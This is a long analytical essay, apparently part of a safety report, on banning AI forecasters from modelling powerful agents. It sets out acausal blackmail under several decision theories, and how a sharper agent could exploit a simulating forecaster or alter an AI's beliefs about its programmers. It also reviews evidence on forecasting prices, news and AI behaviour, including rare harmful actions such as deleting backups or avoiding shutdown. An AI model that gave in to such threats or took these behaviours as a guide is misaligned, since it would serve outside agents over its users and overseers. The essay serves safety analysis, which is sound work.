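The threat calculation has the same form as Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have debated since 1969. A person may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking only the closed box costs $1,000 and may bring in $1,000,000, so K/G is only 0.001. A predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time is sensitive enough to make taking only the closed box the more profitable policy.

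The person choosing corresponds to the distant agent, and the predictor to our AI. Macé, in an online comment, describes such problems as games between a leader, who moves first, and a follower, who sees the move and makes the best reply. A perfect predictor is the follower. An AI that responds to its forecasts of an agent therefore makes that agent the leader, even if the AI acts first.

The agent will use this advantage only if it thinks its choice makes a difference to the forecast, and decision theories disagree about when a choice does.

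Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates a choice only by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change whether the money is already in the box. If a CDT agent is far away and its threats can't cause anything here, it has no reason to spend resources on them.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) considers every correlation between its choice and the outcome, whether or not it is causal. It picks the option that would lead it to expect the most if it learned it had chosen that option. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually find the million, so an EDT agent takes one box. It would threaten our AI whenever making the threat was strong enough evidence that the AI would forecast one.

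Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, counts only some non-causal correlations. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output with the best results, taking into account everywhere that function is computed. Two computations of the same function give the same result for logical reasons, as two calculators do when both add 2 and 2. Levinstein and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An FDT agent therefore takes one box if the predictor computed its decision function, but takes both if the predictor only read something that tends to go with one-boxing.

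An agent can influence a predictor that doesn't reproduce the whole agent. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares imagines Omicron, a weaker predictor that cannot work out what a person will draw but can easily tell whether that person will take one box. Omicron's prediction only has to include the person's decision procedure for a simple problem. A forecaster could be far too weak to follow a superintelligence's reasoning and still be highly sensitive to whether the superintelligence makes threats, so limits on computing power offer less protection against blackmail than against full simulation.

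### Predictors that know only a nationality

According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Functional Decision Theory*, an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem reasons that the predictor must have used some kind of model of her. The philosopher William MacAskill disputes this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The predictor might go only by the person's nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It might instead go by how the person has acted before, or paint a box in the person's favourite colour. None of these predictors runs anything like the person's decision algorithm, yet each can do better than chance.

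MacAskill concludes that an FDT agent would have to take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because most ways of predicting people do not involve running their algorithms. This undermines FDT, since the case for one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory and never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes its prediction.

MacAskill also argues that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction. Suppose some physical process in a person makes one-boxing more likely and also, by a separate route, causes money to appear in the box. This is a mere regularity, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose somebody looks at the process and puts the money in. The observer's understanding of what it is doing could range from slight to full. The process could also become gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point a tiny change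 would reverse the FDT agent's choice, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

There may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours would not. It computes something different from ours if the sign means the same thing there, but differs only in notation if the sign means the opposite.

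Supporters of FDT also disagree about which forecasts give the predicted agent influence over the forecaster. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends the theory with a case in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the hitchhiker seems likely to pay later. People constantly leak information about the rules they follow, so an ordinary driver can predict them to some extent. One commenter objects that a driver who reads facial expressions does not come close to running the hitchhiker's algorithm, so an FDT agent would not pay.

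A ban that covered only forecasters running an agent's algorithm would have all these problems. An inspector could not say when a forecaster that reads an agent's past behaviour had started running the agent's algorithm. The threat can be calculated without classifying the forecaster's method, because p − q can take any value from zero to one. However, the agent's incentive depends on which part of that difference it thinks it can use, and the dispute over decision theory is about that part.

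### A gene test and a simulation that always agree

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the criticism of FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), with an example that bears on sensitivity. A gene that nobody's choice can affect correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. One predictor checks for the gene. Another runs a simulation, which errs in exactly the cases where the gene test errs, so the two always make the same prediction. An FDT agent takes both boxes when the predictor uses the gene and one box when it uses the simulation.

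Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is clearly wrong. If two methods always give the same predictions, the choice of method should make no difference. Suppose both predictors send a signal, and whichever signal arrives first determines what goes in the box. It would be odd to care which predictor's signal arrived first.

The principle is convincing if "always" covers everything the agent might do. Agreement on past cases is not enough, because two forecasters with identical records can still differ in whether their forecasts change with the agent's decision. Suppose an agent without the gene learns how the predictors work and switches to taking both boxes. The simulation would predict the switch, but the gene test would still predict one box. If the gene test also predicted the switch, the gene would depend on the agent's reasoning and would no longer be a fixed trait.

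Bentham's Bulldog also complains that FDT has too little content to recommend anything. An FDT agent has to ask what would follow if a mathematical function gave an output that it cannot give, and nobody has explained how to answer that question. jessicata (2026) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that the facts needed to answer it do not exist, so no one can make the theory precise. Yudkowsky and Soares called a closely related problem perhaps the largest open one in their theory.

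These objections may well succeed against FDT as a theory of rational choice. They are less reassuring about blackmail, because an agent can act on a vague or mistaken theory, and people made threats long before anyone had a theory of threats.

### Links that the agent can find, check and use

In 2026, an academic decision theorist answered MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog with a pragmatic version of FDT that does not need a definition of "same algorithm". The agent starts with the choice CDT recommends. It then looks for correspondences between its own decision process and something else in the world, using ordinary methods such as comparing code, testing both processes on many inputs, and checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. It departs from the CDT choice only if it finds a correspondence that is probably real and can use it to do better.

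On this view, the two calculators correspond because each one's answers can be translated into the other's notation, whether or not they really run the same algorithm. A correspondence can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a very low offer and have nothing else in common. The gene fails the test, which requires the agent to see the gene change with its decision.

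The agent also allows for the chance that it is wrong about the correspondence. If it thinks that a near-simulation of it exists with probability s, the expected value of threatening our AI is 9.8s − 2, since it loses the 2 either way. The threat is therefore worthwhile only if the agent is more than about 20% confident. A distant agent would find it hard to become that confident because it can't run trials on an AI it has never observed, though a superintelligence might simulate the kinds of AI that civilisations tend to build. A rival AI system on Earth could run trials by querying a public forecaster a few thousand times.

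The pragmatic reply accepts MacAskill's point that the recommendation changes abruptly, and even adds that it can change more than once. Four predictors show how:

1. One predictor knows only the agent's nationality. The agent's choice cannot affect this, so it takes both boxes. Scots who realise this do best of all, because the predictor still expects them to take one box and they collect $1,001,000.
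2. A perceptive human has a good but limited sense of who will take one box. There is a real link between the agent's decision process and the prediction, but it is usually too weak to use. The agent normally takes both boxes and the human predicts as much.
3. A full simulator reproduces the agent's decision process. The agent takes one box, because the simulation then does so too.
4. The same simulator faces a sharper agent, which can tell whether it is inside the simulation. This agent takes one box when simulated and both boxes in reality.

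For threats, the equivalent of the nationality case is a forecaster that treats all agents of a kind alike, so no agent gains by threatening it. An agent might gain something by appearing dangerous to the perceptive human, but with a sensitivity of 0.1 it would lose more than it gained in the main example. An agent does have reason to threaten the simulator.

The last case is the most worrying for a ban on modelling powerful agents, since such agents are likely to be sharper than the forecaster. A sharper agent could make threats only inside the simulation and never prepare a real punishment. The AI would wrongly forecast a threat and give in. The agent would gain 9.8 and avoid most of the loss involved in preparing a punishment. So a forecaster can be very inaccurate and still give the predicted agent a lot of influence.

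The pragmatic reply is persuasive about the abrupt changes, because a buyer can also switch from refusing to accepting when a price drops by a cent, and that doesn't make prices ill-defined. But the reply makes influence depend on both the forecaster and the agent it predicts. A forecaster might be safe with an agent that cannot find the correspondence and exploitable by one that can, so a developer cannot certify it as safe without specifying which agents it will predict.

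### Whose decision theory matters

The agent's decision theory determines whether it makes a threat, because the agent decides whether the link to the forecast is worth a sacrifice. The AI forecaster's decision theory matters only once the AI has forecast the threat and must choose whether to give in.

The table shows how much a distant agent would expect to gain from threatening, before subtracting the cost of 2. It also includes a forecaster that reads a fixed trait of the agent that correlates strongly with threatening, such as its type of hardware.

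| How the AI forecasts | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent | Pragmatic FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-simulation (0.99 and 0.01) | 0, unless it may be the simulation | 9.8 | 9.8 | Up to 9.8, depending on its confidence in the link |
| Fixed trait (0.90 and 0.10) | 0 | 8, or 0 if it already knows its trait | 0 | 0 |
| Weak statistics on such traits (0.55 and 0.45) | 0 | 1, or 0 if it already knows its traits | 0 | 0 |
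| Base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exception for the CDT agent comes from a comment under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*. An agent that might be the simulation has an ordinary causal reason to care about its choice, because that choice produces the forecast. Near-simulation can therefore invite threats under all four theories. An EDT agent that knows its own trait learns nothing more about the forecast from its choice, like a Scot who knows that the predictor looks only at nationality.

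If the AI forecasts from past behaviour, a CDT agent on Earth can also build a reputation by making some threats early on, each of which causes later forecasts to change. Or it could send its threat by email, which a ban on modelling would not prevent.

A developer usually won't know which theory a powerful agent follows, so the cautious assumption is that the agent will use any correlation between its policy and the forecast. The full difference p − q is then the right measure of risk.

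### Forecasting threats but never giving in

All these figures assume that the AI gives in to every threat it forecasts. Suppose it gives in only a fraction r of the time. Threatening then pays if

(p − q) × r × G > K

If r is zero, no value of p − q makes the threat worthwhile, so an AI could forecast threats freely without giving anyone a reason to make them. With the near-simulation, G = 10 and K = 2, giving in less than about 20% of the time would also remove that reason. But if G were 1,000, the limit would be about 0.2%, and the sharper agent, which avoids nearly all the downside of threatening, would gain from almost any chance of success. The AI would therefore have to refuse powerful agents practically every time.

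In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes how this influence works between people. Stormy knows about Donald's indiscretion and considers blackmailing him. Refusing to pay would hurt them both, and Donald would be better off paying. Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If she knew that he would expose her no matter how much it hurt him, she would leave him alone.

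In Donald's place, an FDT agent would refuse to pay Stormy and a CDT agent would pay. Schwarz thinks that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 would be insane to refuse, even though people known to refuse are blackmailed less. He also shows how an agent can get this protection without FDT. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down than submit, refusing is the better choice for him even under CDT. A developer could build an AI that assigns very low utility to giving in. Schwarz separates the question of which choice is rational from that of what an engineer should build, and only the second matters for a ban.

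Refusal harms the target when the agent has misjudged it. In MacAskill's example, a person must either take the left-hand box, which contains a bomb, or pay $100 for the empty right-hand one. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left-hand box because it expected the person to pay. On MacAskill's reading of FDT, the person should take the left-hand box and burn to death, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb in it.

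The pragmatic reply is an analogy to ransomware. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only if they predict that the company will pay $100, because attacking a company that refuses wastes effort and attracts the police. Extortionists therefore almost never attack a company known to refuse. In the rare case where one wrongly predicts that such a company will pay, the company loses its data, but the same policy of refusing protects it the rest of the time.

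Whether refusing threats does less harm than giving in depends on how often the AI would still face them and how much damage would follow. Suppose giving in does 10 units of harm to the AI's users each time, and an AI that gives in faces a threat every time. An AI that refuses faces one only when the agent wrongly predicts that it will give in, say 1% of the time. If the agent then does 50 units of damage, refusing leads to 0.5 units of harm on average, far less than 10. If the agent does 10,000 units of damage, the average is 100, far more than 10. The developer can't solve this by making an exception for enormous threats, because agents would then make enormous threats.

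Deterrence also requires the agent to know that the AI refuses. Even a distant agent, if it knows the AI well enough to be confident that the AI will forecast its threat, probably also knows what the AI will do with the forecast.

Refusing might also attract punishment. In a variation that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the closed box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. So which disposition does better depends on which predictors people are likely to meet. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that one can imagine an equal and opposite case for every such demon, so they cancel out. The cases need not be equally likely, but an agent gains nothing by punishing refusal if doing so harms the agent and persuades nobody to give in. Blackmailers are a more serious concern because they have a motive.

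The hardest part of the policy is recognising a threat. Users should respond to a forecast that a trader will sell if the price falls below 50, or that a coding agent will delete a directory unless someone stops it. A threat is different because the agent adopts its behaviour to change somebody's response. To tell them apart, the AI has to judge whether the agent would behave the same way if it expected to be ignored. That requires a model of the agent's goals, so an AI that refuses threats from other AI systems on Earth needs the modelling that the ban forbids. A more capable agent could also disguise a threat as a warning or an offer.

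With distant superintelligences, it is enough for the AI to follow a cruder rule and never change its actions because of what one of them might do in response. This loses almost nothing, since no known task requires the AI to change its actions for that reason, and it would still protect the AI if a ban on thinking about distant superintelligences failed. The rule would also have to cover anyone who reads the forecasts, because a threat still works if the AI refuses and its user gives in.

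Refusing demands does not reduce the danger of running a hostile or suffering mind inside a simulation. It also fails against a superintelligence that changes the AI's beliefs about who its programmers are, because the AI would think it was following its programmers' wishes and would not see a demand to refuse.

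## What forecasting without agent models costs

A forecaster loses almost nothing by ignoring distant superintelligences. If it is also banned from modelling agents on Earth, it can use only statistical forecasts and may lose accuracy. Researchers have rarely measured this loss directly, but tests from 2025 and 2026 show how well various methods predict prices, news and the behaviour of AI systems. A few experiments also show how much a forecaster gains from knowing what the other agents will do.

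### Random traders in an efficient market

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in an experimental market with programs that submitted random bids and offers. A trade took place when a bid met an offer. The programs' only restriction was a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from paying more than the item was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their cost. This constraint was enough to raise the market's allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve, to nearly 100%.

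Suppose, for example, that two buyers value an item at 10 and 6, and two sellers can supply one each at costs of 2 and 8. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, for a gain of 8. Without a budget constraint, random traders might then also trade the item that costs 8 to the buyer who values it at 6, reducing the total gain to 6. The constraint prevents this second trade because no price suits both sides. It does not guarantee the best outcome, since the buyer at 10 might trade with the seller at 8 and the buyer at 6 with the seller at 2, which also gives a total gain of 6, or 75% efficiency.

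Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated their results but found that they depend crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the market's rules. This limits how widely the result applies, but it also supports the idea that rules can matter more than the traders' reasoning. Models with random traders also explain some behaviour that standard theory does not. In standard theory, a price floor below the equilibrium price or a ceiling above it should have no effect, but in laboratory markets both do. The zero-intelligence model in *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) accounts for many of these discrepancies, but not all.

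Efficiency concerns who ends up with the goods. A market can allocate them well while its next price remains very hard to predict, so none of this shows that a forecaster can predict tomorrow's price.

### Forecasting prices from past prices

Time-series foundation models are neural networks trained on many kinds of numerical data so that they can forecast a new series without further training. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested five of them on futures on two American share indices, the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. Each model received the last 400 minutes of trading and forecast the price change over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes. The benchmark was a forecast of no change.

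With four ways of presenting the data, this gave 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market. None beat the no-change forecast, and the best had an average error about 0.7% larger. On a separate sample from September and October 2026, none of the 120 combinations tested beat it either. When Upadhyay planted a strong artificial signal in the data, the models recovered part of it at the five-minute horizon, so they could detect patterns to some extent.

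Some common measures would have made the models look skilful. Their forecasts of the price level had a correlation above 0.9996 with the actual prices, but the no-change forecast had an even higher one. For the Nasdaq contract, one model also beat a standard method for forecasting volatility (the size of price movements) by about 3%, but a weighted average of recent squared price changes, already part of that model's input, beat that method by 4.5%.

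Other tests have given similar results. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) found that improvements over a random walk were "sparse and small" for individual shares. Upadhyay cites a study by Konat and Sarwas in which four pretrained models did not outperform a random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments.

So for short-term forecasts of liquid markets, a developer who follows the ban can use the no-change forecast and do at least as well as these models. But none of the tests included a forecaster that modelled the traders, so they don't show what one would gain. A firm with a profitable model of its rivals would also have good reason not to publish it.

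The no-change forecast is hard to beat largely because prices already reflect traders' reasoning. Suppose a trader studies an AI company, concludes that its next model will disappoint customers, and sells its shares. The price falls, and a forecaster that copies the new price benefits from the trader's modelling without representing the company itself. A developer that bans agent models therefore loses little by copying prices, but if every trader had to follow the same ban, the price would contain less information. Copying also gives AI traders some influence over the forecast, because they can move the price.

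### News forecasts with and without a market price

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of forecasting, measures how much of this borrowing goes on. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, where the crowd's forecast or the market price estimates an event's probability. Forecasters can see a value from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting that value unchanged scores 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

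ForecastBench's organisers also ran their own language models on the same questions with and without the price. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so these models would have done better by copying the price. They lacked the search tools of the strongest entries, and a good forecasting system would lose less without the price. Even so, Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

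Cassi AI's system, at 76.6, and the median of a group of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), at 75.6, came closest. Each beats the price if tested alone, and Dominus considers testing them alone fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The next month, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems had probably reached that level, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

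The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute acknowledges that this makes the comparison less reliable over time. This is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable.

Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid both problems, because professionals and AI bots forecast the same questions in the same season and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. One question from spring 2026, which closely resembles forecast B, asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15. On 99 shared questions, a team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points per question below a team of ten professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. *FutureEval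 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points, which is far from statistically significant.

These bots still borrow other people's analysis of what companies and governments want, though less directly, because they search the news, which is full of it. Metaculus also tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, which favours a base rate, and to describe one scenario in which the event happens and another in which it doesn't. These scenarios may well include somebody's plans.

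Nobody appears to have published a test of how much worse a news forecaster does without reasoning about the actors. A researcher could run the same bot twice on each question, once with an instruction to consider every actor's goals and once with an instruction to use only past frequencies. If the differences between the two runs varied as much as those between the bots and the professionals, measuring the effect to within one point would take about 1,300 questions. The researcher would also have to examine the bot's internal workings, since a model instructed to ignore goals might still use them.

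Past frequencies seem to be a poor guide to at least one subject, AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it has since solved one. Some experts do not think there is a systematic problem. But forecast B concerns an AI company, so a developer should not assume that the good average results apply to that forecast.

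Alexander also says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy. The Lucas critique applies to questions of this kind.

### What knowing the other actors' moves is worth

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing test in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They asked language models to predict what would happen next when several actors make decisions at once. Each model was given either one actor's upcoming action or the upcoming actions of all the actors. The difference between a model's results in the two conditions shows how much a perfect prediction of the other actors' actions would help that model.

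One setting was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets that all take effect at the same time. A fine-tuned model, Qwen3-8B, predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it had everyone's orders, and 20.8% of the time when it had only one player's. In the phases when units move and fight, the model with one player's orders did no better than a simple rule that carried out those orders and assumed that everyone else did nothing. Both were right less than 2% of the time.

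The other setting was Polymarket, a prediction market, where the task was to predict whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. LightGBM, a statistical method based on decision trees, was right 61.4% of the time without the other traders' orders and 68.8% of the time when given every recorded order in advance, a gain of only 7.4 percentage points. A forecaster that had to predict the orders would presumably gain less.

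Ni and colleagues also asked the language models to predict the other actors' behaviour as part of their answer. These are the results without the others' orders, with that extra request, and with the actual orders:

| Setting and model | Own actor's orders only | Also asked to predict the others | Given the others' orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, Qwen3-8B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 65.1% |
| Diplomacy, GPT-6-Sol | 7.5% | 11.9% | 40.5% |
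| Polymarket, Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 60.4% | 66.1% |
| Polymarket, GPT-6-Sol | 48.5% | 52.6% | 54.6% |

In Diplomacy, the request recovered only 5% of the gap for Qwen3-8B and 13% for GPT-6-Sol. On Polymarket, it recovered about two thirds of the gap for GPT-6-Sol, but the model's 52.6% was still well below LightGBM's 61.4%. A developer who wanted the best price forecast would therefore still choose the statistical method.

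These figures suggest that banning agent models would harm forecasts most where a few actors determine the outcome, as in the earlier example of one trader who dominates a market, but that current models could capture only a small part of the benefit a good agent model would bring there. The comparison is imperfect because a model may represent the other players even when nobody asks about them. If so, forecasts would lose more without agent models than they gain from the extra request.

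### Predicting another AI's answers

For forecast C, the forecaster might be built from the same model as the agent it predicts. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether this helps. They fine-tuned a language model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then asked it about hypothetical situations. In a typical question, they gave it the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and tested both on new kinds of task.

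Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted them. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples, still below Llama's 48.5%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". They did not test this mechanism, but it would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can hardly compose a whole story internally before giving its first word.

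If the explanation is right, the 13.3-percentage-point gap between 48.5% and 35.2% is a rough estimate of how much simulation adds to a large record of past behaviour on such tasks. A developer might lose as much by choosing a forecaster from a different model family to avoid acquired traits.

The advantage may come more from similarity than from self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that differences in training data or inductive bias could produce it without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Song and colleagues that models predict similar models better, with no further advantage for predicting themselves. This dispute matters a great deal for claims about introspection but much less for the ban, since on either account the forecaster does better because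 its machinery resembles the agent's.

The advantage also disappears on some more practical questions. When Binder and colleagues tested whether a model would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?", Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. Two studies from 2026 point the same way:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
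- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model's own predictions. The predictor's general capability seemed to matter at least as much.

There is also recent evidence on the other side. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that outsiders predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanation of an answer than from the explanation of a different model that had given the same answer.

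*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which tested models' predictions of their own measured behaviour, probably offers the most useful comparison for monitoring. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.04 when the models had only an abstract description of the behaviour, and 0.19 when they had a record of their past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 from the same record. These correlations are all weak, but the analyst was not at a disadvantage for lacking access to the models' internals. It may have inferred goals from the record, so the result does not show how well a purely statistical forecast would do.

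### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A coding agent may behave well in a thousand tests and still delete somebody's backups once a million people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, estimates such risks without explaining why the model misbehaves.

For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. This is usually tiny but seldom exactly zero. They convert it to a score,

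ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the number of prompts on the other. Extending the line gives the probability to expect from the worst prompt in a much larger set.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a directory without asking in 0.1% of runs on the worst of 100 prompts, and in 1% of runs on the worst of 1,000. These probabilities are 10^(−3) and 10^(−2), so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of 10^(−1.33), or about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

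Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

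The method assumes that the prompts in real use resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, or when users adapt their requests to the model's responses. An agent's multiple-choice answers may also be weak evidence of what it does with real tools.

A line fitted to ten scores contains no goals or beliefs, so fitting it would comply with almost any version of the ban. But somebody has to run the agent to get the scores. A developer can run its own coding agent and give the forecaster only the results. If the forecaster ran a copy of the agent, it would be simulating the agent. Nobody can collect these scores from a rival's secret system or a distant superintelligence.

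### Playing poker without studying the opponents

Some tasks require good decisions more than good forecasts. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus worked out its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, and it never adapted to its opponents' observed habits.

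The approach comes from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, each player in equilibrium picks one of the three moves at random with equal probability. A player who does this breaks even on average against anyone who cannot foresee the random choices. An equilibrium strategy gives a similar guarantee in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, like the calibration guarantees discussed earlier.

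In exchange for this safety, the player makes no special effort to profit from an opponent's mistakes. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round, while the equilibrium player gains nothing on average. But a player who always plays paper will lose every round once the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Brown and Sandholm add that existing methods for exploiting opponents need too many observations to compete with humans in large games. They did not measure how much more Pluribus could have won with a good model of each opponent.

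Pluribus relied on rough assumptions about poker players in general, but had no model of any particular player. Its copies all played to win chips, and when it searched ahead during a hand, it gave each player a choice of four ways to continue. A ban on modelling powerful agents could reasonably permit this, although a rule against representing any goals would not.

The approach may not carry over to other settings. With more than two players, even if each follows an equilibrium strategy, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Facebook AI gives the example of players who each choose a place on a ring and want to be far from the others. Spacing themselves evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it, and players who choose independently will probably not pick the same one. Pluribus's algorithms had no guarantee of finding an equilibrium in six-player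 poker, but they worked well in practice.

The difficulty is greater outside games. Poker has fixed rules, a known list of moves and a payoff everyone can count. An AI negotiating with another company's AI does not know what the other side wants. It has to find this out, which is already agent modelling, before it can write down the game it is supposed to solve.

The Diplomacy experiments by Ni and colleagues suggest how large the loss could be. An agent chose among up to ten sets of orders by using a language model to predict the result of each. This worked nearly as well as using the game's rules engine when the model was given the other players' orders. Without those orders, the agent gained almost nothing from having more options, although the model predicted that it would gain.

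### Measured costs by task

The table lists the main results. An agent model's contribution counts as measured only if an experiment compared forecasts made with something close to an agent model to forecasts made without it.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | What an agent model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating goods in an auction (Gode and Sunder) | Random bids under a budget constraint | Close to 100% of possible gains | Very little, since almost no gains remain |
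| Forecast A: index futures over 5 to 120 minutes (Upadhyay) | No change | Unbeaten by foundation models in 160 comparisons | Not measured |
| Forecast A: direction of a Polymarket price over an hour (Ni and colleagues) | LightGBM | 61.4% | Not measured; knowing the other traders' orders adds 7.4 points |
| Next board in Diplomacy (Ni and colleagues) | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with one player's orders | 20.8% | 2.1 points when asked to predict the others; knowing their orders adds 44.3 |
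| Forecast B: ForecastBench market questions (Dominus) | Copying the price shown | 70.93 on the index | Not measured; the best system scores 76.6 |
| Forecast B: Metaculus questions (Wilson) | Team of ten bots | 0.26 points behind professionals | Not measured |
| Forecast C: short answers by another model (Binder and colleagues) | Training on the other model's past answers | 35.2% | 13.3 points, if self-prediction works by simulation |
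| Forecast C: whether a model changes its answer when challenged (Binder and colleagues) | Training on the other model's past behaviour | 76.5% | No gain from self-prediction, which reached 74.5% |
| Forecast C: rare harmful responses (Jones and colleagues) | Line through the ten highest scores | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time | Not measured |
| Six-player poker (Brown and Sandholm) | Fixed strategy from self-play | Beat elite professionals | Not measured |

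## Writing the rule and applying it to the three forecasts

How much a ban reduces forecasting accuracy depends on its wording. The ban could refer to the training data, the permitted kinds of model, the contents of the network, the forecast's sensitivity to the agent's policy, or the harm it is meant to prevent. Each wording forbids some harmless forecasters and allows some dangerous ones.

### Banning the data

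Under the simplest rule, the developer removes text about powerful agents before training, and a checker measures how much remains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the main training data. The resulting models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, the average score on seven general benchmarks was 0.48, compared with 0.49 without the filter. Neither team tested how well the models forecast what AI systems do.

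This rule removes a lot of harmless text. Suppose 1% of a million documents concern powerful agents, and a keyword list catches 95% of those but also flags 8% of the rest. The developer deletes 9,500 relevant documents and 79,200 irrelevant ones, and still misses 500. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains that models can learn from short passages, so a filter that removes whole documents must discard the harmless text around those passages to catch them all. The rule would also remove the release dates used to calculate a base rate for forecast B and the logs used for a tally for forecast C.

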